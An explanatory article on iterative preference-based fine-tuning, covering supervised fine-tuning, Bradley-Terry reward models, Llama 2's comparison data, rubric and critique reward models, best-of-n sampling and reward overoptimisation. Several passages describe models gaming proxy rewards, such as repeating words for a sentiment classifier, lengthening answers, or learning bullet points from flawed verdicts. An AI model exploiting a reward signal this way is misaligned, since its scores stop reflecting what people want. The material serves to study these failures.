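# Iterative preference-based fine-tuning of language models

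## Background: how a language model is improved in rounds

Iterative preference-based fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, people compare the answers and say which they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on the answers that the second model rates highest, and the next round begins with people comparing the new version's answers. Developers use the method to improve qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as how good a summary is or how helpful a reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that leading systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training.

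### What pretraining and supervised fine-tuning produce

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it works through a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives a probability for a whole passage:

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

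This stage produces the base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. Lambert gives a longer example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but instead of stopping it went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar.

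Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model that habit. It continues the same next-token training on prompts paired with answers to imitate, usually counting only the model's errors on the answer. Afterwards the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. SFT can use far less data than pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe many later projects copied, used roughly 10,000 examples.

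Imitation has limits, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong one of two synonyms. It also rewards the model for reproducing every demonstration, including poor ones. And a model trained only on human text must build on its own words when it is used, so small departures from human text can lead to text unlike any it saw in training.

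### Why people compare answers instead of writing them

One remedy would be to pay for better demonstrations, but it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert counts this among the main intuitions for why preference data works so well. The usual explanation is that a writer has to search a vast space of possible texts for a good one, while a judge only has to assess the candidates provided. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that any judge can in principle write by going through candidates until one passes, so the two jobs differ in how much searching they require. Where quality is a matter of taste, the judge is only approximately right, so using it to pick an answer raises the expected quality of the result but does not guarantee a good one.

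Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, for more than one reason. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a name on a list, which is easier than recalling it, and checking a solution to a computational problem, which is often easier than finding one. It treats aesthetic judgment as a further case, since many people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could not write a line of it.

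Judging is not always easier than writing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that writing gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows, because the writer needs only one of them, while the judge may have to decide borderline cases. For example, most readers can quickly name a novel published before 1900, but they may have to look up an obscure title that someone else suggests. Close pairs are also hard to judge. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and about 65% on the hardest, which were two varied samples from a single trained model. Guessing would give 50%. Iterative fine-tuning keeps producing pairs of this hard kind, because it samples both answers from the same model.

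People also find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their project. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the changing model's output. Such drift would be a particular problem in a process that runs for several rounds.

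### Policy, comparison and reward model

The language model being improved is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible answer $y$. A comparison is a record that a judge preferred one of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from many comparisons to give any answer a single number, its score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer judges will prefer. Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs the score.

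The strongest results in fine-tuning have come from this two-stage procedure, even though the policy could learn from the comparisons directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, observe that passing preferences through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling more answers from the policy creates none. Of the explanations they examined for why the procedure still does better, the best supported applies when judging answers is simpler than writing them. A reward model is then easier to learn than a policy, and it limits the search to policies that score well under a simple reward model.

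### One round on one prompt

Suppose an SFT model and a first reward model already exist, and the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The policy generates four answers, which differ because sampling is random. The first is to rub the wax with a wet cloth while it is still warm, which spreads it. The second is to let the wax harden, scrape it off and draw out the rest with a warm iron over paper. The third gives the same advice after three paragraphs on the history of candles, and the fourth is to buy a new tablecloth.

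The reward model scores the four answers at, say, −0.6, 1.8, 0.7 and −1.1. The second answer is kept because it has the highest score, and the others are discarded. This step is called best-of-n sampling, here with n = 4. The policy is then trained further, by supervised fine-tuning, on the prompt and its selected answer, along with the selected answers for thousands of other prompts. Selection and training together are called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Real projects generate more than four answers per prompt; according to Lambert, successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more.

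The policy has now moved, and KL divergence measures how far:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the policy before the change and $\pi$ is the policy after it. Suppose the old policy gave each of the four kinds of answer a probability of 0.25, and the new one gives 0.7 to the scrape-and-iron answer and 0.1 to each of the others. The divergence is then 0.7 × log 2.8 + 0.3 × log 0.4, or about 0.45 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the policy had not changed, the divergence would be zero.

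The distance matters because the reward model learned from comparisons of the old policy's answers. The further the new policy moves, the less its answers resemble the ones the judges compared, and the less reason there is to trust the reward model's scores. The judges therefore compare new answers from the current policy, and these comparisons are known as on-policy data. Most of the answers will now describe a method that gets the wax off, so the judges may have to choose based on finer details that the earlier comparisons barely covered, such as whether an answer warns about scorching synthetic fabric. Training the reward model again on the old and new comparisons together completes the round.

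Many projects replace the select-and-imitate step with reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer according to its score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for optimising a policy in this way against a reward model that learned from human comparisons. It commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

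Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's average value is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. In one experiment without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive sentiment, as measured by an automatic classifier, and the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

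### From video clips to summaries, 2017 to 2020

Researchers were training software agents on human judgments well before they applied the approach to language models. In the TAMER system, for instance, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind later applied the idea to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted a method for teaching behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. These choices trained a reward model while the agent learned from the rewards it predicted. The robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Across the main experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents'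 behaviour.

In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during training and cannot all be collected beforehand. Their early evidence came from a test with simulated judges, in which they collected all comparisons at the beginning. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In the game of Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over.

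Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Labelers saw four samples at a time and chose the best. For story continuation, 5,000 choices were enough for people to prefer the new model to the original in 88% of cases when the target style was cheerful and 86% when it was vividly descriptive. For summarisation, they used 60,000 choices.

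They also tested whether the timing of the labels matters. In the online condition, labelers judged the current policy's output throughout training, and the reward model was retrained 19 times. In the offline condition, labelers judged only the original model's output. The timing made no difference on the style tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the online model 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of human evaluations. For summaries of news articles, the figure was 65%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because training runs varied a good deal and repeating them was expensive, but its direction agrees with the Pong result.

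A more serious problem with the summaries was that the online models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers still preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, probably in part because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. Online collection had made such habits hard to catch. By the time the system identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model, and a bug in any one component stopped the whole process. Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed working in the batched rounds used today, in which researchers collect labels, train the reward model, fine-tune the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then collect the next batch from the new policy.

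Stiennon and colleagues adopted it for summaries of Reddit posts, with closer supervision of the labelers and larger models. Labelers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned by imitation alone. Some of this is due to longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers the results of the models trained on feedback by about five percentage points. The team trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected by then, from about 10,800 for the first to nearly 65,000 for the last. The comparisons used for the first generation included only human-written summaries and samples from an SFT model. By the fourth, thousands of the comparisons involved policies trained with reinforcement learning. To detect shifts in the labelers' standards, the team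 repeated a comparison between the SFT model and the references in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant.

Anthropic and Meta later built chat models through the same kind of successive stages. The summarisation project cannot show how much each round contributed, because the team chose its policies as it went and improved its data cleaning and training settings at the same time. Other evidence is therefore needed to establish whether repeated rounds keep helping, and for how long. It is also unclear what carries over to new domains. The Reddit-trained models wrote good summaries of news articles too, which is encouraging, but the task and the language were the same. A third open question is how much the base model must already contain before the rounds begin. If none of the four answers about candle wax had mentioned an iron, no reward model could have picked one that did.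 Lambert holds that base models determine most of what a lightly fine-tuned model can become, and that this view fits less well as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning.

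## Training a reward model on human comparisons

The reward model learned to produce scores, such as the 1.8 for the scrape-and-iron answer, from records that show only which of two answers a person preferred. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) is still the best-documented account of a company doing this on a large scale. It describes how Meta trained the chat model Llama 2-Chat.

### Collecting the pairs

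Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers to it and chose one. The answers came from two variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). This made the pairs more varied. Annotators also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Comparing only two answers at a time let the team cover the widest range of prompts.

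Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as a detailed recipe for a bomb. In the safety data, 18% of pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe alternative, 47% had two safe answers, and 35% had two unsafe answers. Meta excluded every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the data reflect its policy as well as the annotators' judgment.

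Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as annotators joined and got faster. This was more than twenty times the number Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries. Meta also mixed in public preference datasets and saw no harm from them.

### From two answers to one number

A reward model can be made from a language model by replacing its token predictor with a layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WorldPM*). By that token, the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. The rest of the network stays, including what it learned in pretraining. Meta started its reward model from a copy of the chat model, reasoning that a reward model with different knowledge might favour invented facts.

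Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one,

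$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the judge preferred the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 in either case.

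Each label widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. Suppose the first answer scores 1 point higher, which means the model gives it a 0.73 probability of being preferred. A label favoring the first answer widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27, and a label favoring the second narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. If 73 judges in 100 prefer the first answer, these updates cancel and the gap settles at 1. The gap therefore measures how much judges agree, so a small improvement that everyone notices will produce a larger gap than a big one that divides opinion.

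The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and the added constant could be different for each prompt. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning. A score of 1.8 for advice about wax and 0.9 for a poem doesn't mean the advice is better, because no judge compared them. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected, since it ranks answers to the same prompt. Some reinforcement-learning methods avoid the problem by subtracting the average score of the answers to each prompt. The size of the differences does matter, and doubling every score would raise the 73% prediction to 88%.

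In practice, the scores are more comparable across prompts than the loss requires, probably because one network produces all of them. When Meta had people rate individual answers on a seven-point scale, the reward models' average scores followed the ratings well.

A comparison also doesn't record why the judge chose one answer over the other, though the judge may have weighed accuracy, tone, length and safety. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on a public Anthropic dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Oprea and Bâra then gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. The best model's score rose to 0.84, so the pairs contained usable information that the models had missed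 when given only the text.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals conflict and a single model would also have to identify adversarial prompts. Meta also trained each model on some of the other's data. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs for which each model scored the annotators' chosen answer higher.

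| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |

Training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety improved accuracy more on helpfulness than on safety. The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety pairs, while the safety model did poorly on helpfulness pairs. Much of the test set consisted of pairs close in quality, which helps explain the low averages for all the models. OpenAI's GPT-4, asked simply to pick the better answer, scored about 58% on both sets.

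To make use of the four strength ratings, the team subtracted a margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin is large when the annotator marked one answer as significantly better and zero for near ties. With a margin of 1, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes them apart more strongly. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, accuracy rose only slightly, from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with one. Margins about three times as large raised it to 80.7% but slightly hurt accuracy on near ties. The margin also drove scores towards two extremes. Touvron and colleagues considered this a possible problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how scores are distributed.

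Over successive batches of Meta's comparisons, the share of near ties grew and the share of clear preferences shrank. This happened because fine-tuning on the preferred answers makes bad answers rarer, so judges more often compare two good ones, on which they agree less. That disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. If 55% of judges would pick the first answer, even a perfect predictor matches a judge's choice only 55% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall over several rounds without the reward model getting worse. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. This is convincing for early rounds but less so for later ones, when few sampled pairs differ clearly.

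### What size and data improve

Larger reward models were more accurate in Meta's tests, and accuracy was still rising when the team stopped collecting data. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, studied scaling with far more data by using votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange in place of paid annotators. They paired replies to the same question that had different vote totals, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of test.

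With more training data, reward models of every size got steadily better at spotting planted flaws, such as a factual error or a fluent answer that misses the question. On judging answers with a known solution, in mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test, the 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model did not learn to do any of them. More data did not improve predictions of subjective preferences at any size, whether the labels came from visitors to a public chatbot site, trained annotators or GPT-4, and the 72-billion model predicted these preferences no better than the 7-billion one.

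Style explains part of this. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the validation pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. Nearly all its later improvement was on the second group. It was learning to rely less on length, while some of the subjective tests still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one on most of these tests. Even then, more data did not help, and Wang and colleagues do not settle why. Disagreement among judges would explain a plateau, but not the cases in which the loss rose.

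Training on forum data first also helped the model learn from human comparisons. When the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on about 7,000 comparisons, the earlier forum training raised its accuracy on mathematics pairs from 69.9% to 77.2% and its agreement with people's general preferences from 64.8% to 66.7%. Both gains were smaller with 800,000 comparisons.

Accuracy matters only if it leads to better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured that directly in a simulation. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge, a role known as the gold reward model, and labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from these labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The theory behind the experiment limits the gain in true quality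 to

$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, $s$ the spread of quality among answers, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from counting the relevant answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is roughly $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

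If the gain follows the square root of $\log M$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The measurements fitted that curve closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest model, where 1 is a perfect fit. They fitted a plain logarithm almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain, but the gain clearly does not grow in proportion to the data. Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen in advance. They leave open how much fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers could improve on this rate.

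The size of the reward model matters in real training too. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with the largest reward model, which had 72 billion parameters, scored highest on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers, even after a correction for style. Policies trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised their scores largely by writing longer answers. The larger model also added about 3% on competition mathematics but made almost no difference on code.

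### Reward models that write a critique

Since about 2024, many developers have let the language model keep its ability to write, so that it can assess answers in words before giving a verdict. The verdict can be a grade for one answer, such as 3 out of 5, or a choice between two. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) adds that the text can also explain the grade and suggest improvements.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek's version, in which the model writes principles suited to the prompt, then uses them to criticise each answer and grade it from 1 to 10. The model is first trained to imitate its own critiques, using only those whose grades agree with the known preference and excluding prompts that it always gets right. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the best answer gets the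 top grade and −1 otherwise.

A reward model that writes critiques can use more computing time to grade more accurately. Its critiques vary from run to run, whereas a reward model with a single numerical output returns the same number every time. Adding up the grades from eight critiques averages out some of the bad ones and allows finer distinctions than a ten-point scale. Another model can discard the weakest critiques before the grades are added.

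Good principles help models judge responses, but models do not reliably come up with them. On a set of difficult chat pairs, Google's Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with principles that had already led to correct verdicts. The last figure overstates what is achievable in practice, because choosing those principles required knowing the right answers. GPT-4o did not improve when it used its own principles.

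A reward model can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but it does so because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, had reasons that did not match the reference explanation. Training on verdicts alone can make this worse. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the reward also required a sound reason, that share fell to 29.2% and accuracy reached 76.3%.

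### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric makes the reasons explicit before anyone judges an answer. It lists criteria with weights, positive for what the answer should do and negative for what it should avoid, and a language model decides which ones the answer meets. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the usual way of turning these decisions into a reward:

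$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For the wax prompt, a rubric might give 5 points for a method that removes the wax without spreading it, 2 for a warning about synthetic fabric, and −1 for padding. The scrape-and-iron answer then gets 5/7, or 0.71, and the same advice after three paragraphs on the history of candles gets 4/7, or 0.57. A rubric whose only criterion is a correct final answer amounts to the kind of automatic check used in mathematics.

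*EvoRS* (2026) traces how rubrics moved from broad principles meant for every prompt to criteria written for a single task or prompt, and then to criteria that change during training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model search for relevant facts and typical mistakes, then condense them into points that a judge can check one at a time. It reports competitive results from only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples.

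Rubrics, like comparisons, become less useful as training proceeds. Once every sampled answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer helps rank the answers. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the rubric as the policy improves. Training on rubrics can also improve some skills while weakening others. In a comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), Rubicon-Preview, a model trained on rubrics, beat its starting model on several open-ended writing tests but was worse at following precise instructions. The paper proposes supplementing the rubric with small programs that check hard constraints, such as a word limit.

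### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a set of answers whose ranking is already known. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, had become a poor guide by late 2024, when *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

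*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. A separate group of questions has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The best model averaged 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

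The benchmark score predicts well how good a reward model is at selecting answers. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

The results differed when the team used 17 of the reward models to train one policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all led to about the same performance, provided the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models. When they did not, performance dropped sharply, and some of the highest scorers on the benchmark were of little use. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward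 model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

Lai and colleagues found an even starker case among reward models that write critiques. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reason was also sound. Those figures are probably too high, because they come from a small group of models, several of which the team had trained to give sound reasons, and because a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged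 whether the reasons matched them.

Another weakness of plain accuracy is that it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. In best-of-n sampling, ranking two poor answers in the wrong order does no harm if a good one outscores both, but ranking a bad answer first means it gets selected. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, too, some errors are harmless and a few even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does to training. These usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, though in some experiments the correlation was still weak.

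## Best-of-n sampling: what selection gains and when it backfires

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is the simplest way to turn a reward model's scores into better answers. It leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer can switch to a new reward model without retraining the policy. Because n is the only setting, one can calculate the gain from selection when the scores are right, and then see how much of it remains when they are wrong.

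### The gain with a perfect scorer

Suppose the reward model ranks answers exactly as the judges would, with no ties, and the judges compare the best of n answers with one fresh answer from the same policy. Because all n + 1 answers come from the same policy, each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh answer wins only if it is the best, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so the selected answer wins with probability n/(n + 1).

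The KL divergence takes one more step. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that are worse than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below some value $u$ only if all n answers do, and the chance of that is $u^n$. Its density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, against 1 for a random answer, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers:

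$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table gives both results for three values of n. Its last two columns show gains in standard deviations and assume that quality is normally distributed. The final column applies the limit of $\sqrt{2K}$ that Aouad and colleagues proved for any policy at a KL divergence of $K$.

| n | Beats a fresh answer | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain in quality | Most that any policy could gain at this KL |
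|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Returns diminish quickly as n grows. Going from 4 answers to 16 adds 14 points to the win rate, but going from 16 to 64 adds only 4, because the selected answer is already near the top of the policy's range and most further samples fall below it. The compute required grows in proportion to n and is needed every time the model is used, unless the developer trains the model on the selected answers.

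Best-of-n nonetheless achieves more than 90% of the gain possible at the same KL divergence in every row. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The factor $nu^{n-1}$ has this form if the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. So no policy with the same KL divergence can achieve a higher average log rank.

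In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). They give the example of a policy with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, selection can at most make the good answer certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate cannot exceed 75%, counting ties as half, because half of all fresh answers are as good as the selected one.

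The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. This bound is tiny for a paragraph of advice but can be large for a one-word reply. In the tablecloth example, there are four kinds of answer, each with probability 0.25. The best of four samples is the scrape-and-iron answer 68% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.59 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula.

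### Coverage: whether there is a good answer to find

The win rate and KL divergence in the table are the same for a strong policy and a weak one, because they compare the policy only with itself. A selected answer can beat 98% of the policy's other answers and still be wrong. Whether selection finds a good answer depends on coverage, which is how much probability the policy already gives to good answers. If that probability is $p$, all n samples miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of drawing at least one good answer is

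$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 64 samples, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47% if $p$ is 1% and 6% if $p$ is 0.1%. Raising that chance to 50% takes 69 samples when $p$ is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Easier prompts need fewer samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a 97% chance from ten samples when $p$ is 30%.

The benefit of extra samples therefore shrinks at different rates for different prompts. On an easy prompt, the tenth sample adds almost nothing. When $p$ is very small, the chance of success is at first close to $np$, so it grows nearly in proportion to $n$. With $p$ at 0.1%, going from 64 samples to 256 raises the chance of success from 6% to 23%. Pretraining largely determines which prompts are easy and which have a very small $p$.

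Best-of-n sampling returns a good answer only if at least one sample is good and the reward model ranks a good one first. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that comparisons record which answer is better, but not whether either is acceptable. On a hard prompt, each additional sample is another chance for a bad answer to score highly. In Rho and Lee's test on writing with a given sentiment, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32.

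One method lets annotators reject all the answers they are shown. Training fixes the score of this "outside option" at zero, so a positive score means people would probably accept the answer. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack this fixed reference point. The system can then sample in small batches, stop as soon as an answer passes a threshold, and decline to reply if none does. With a strict threshold, this cut failures by 70%. With settings chosen for speed, it made generation 22% faster on average.

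### What happens when the scorer is wrong

In practice the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and selection favours answers that it scores too highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation occurs when raising the score further stops improving true quality or starts to reduce it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used its labels on pairs of answers to instructions to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and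 tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly errors accumulate. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

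The best value of n is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, quality peaks at a divergence of 2.8 nats, or 43 samples. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 moves the peak to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and raises the gain at the peak by 50%. This sensitivity helps explain why rules of thumb about n do not transfer well from one reward model to another. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

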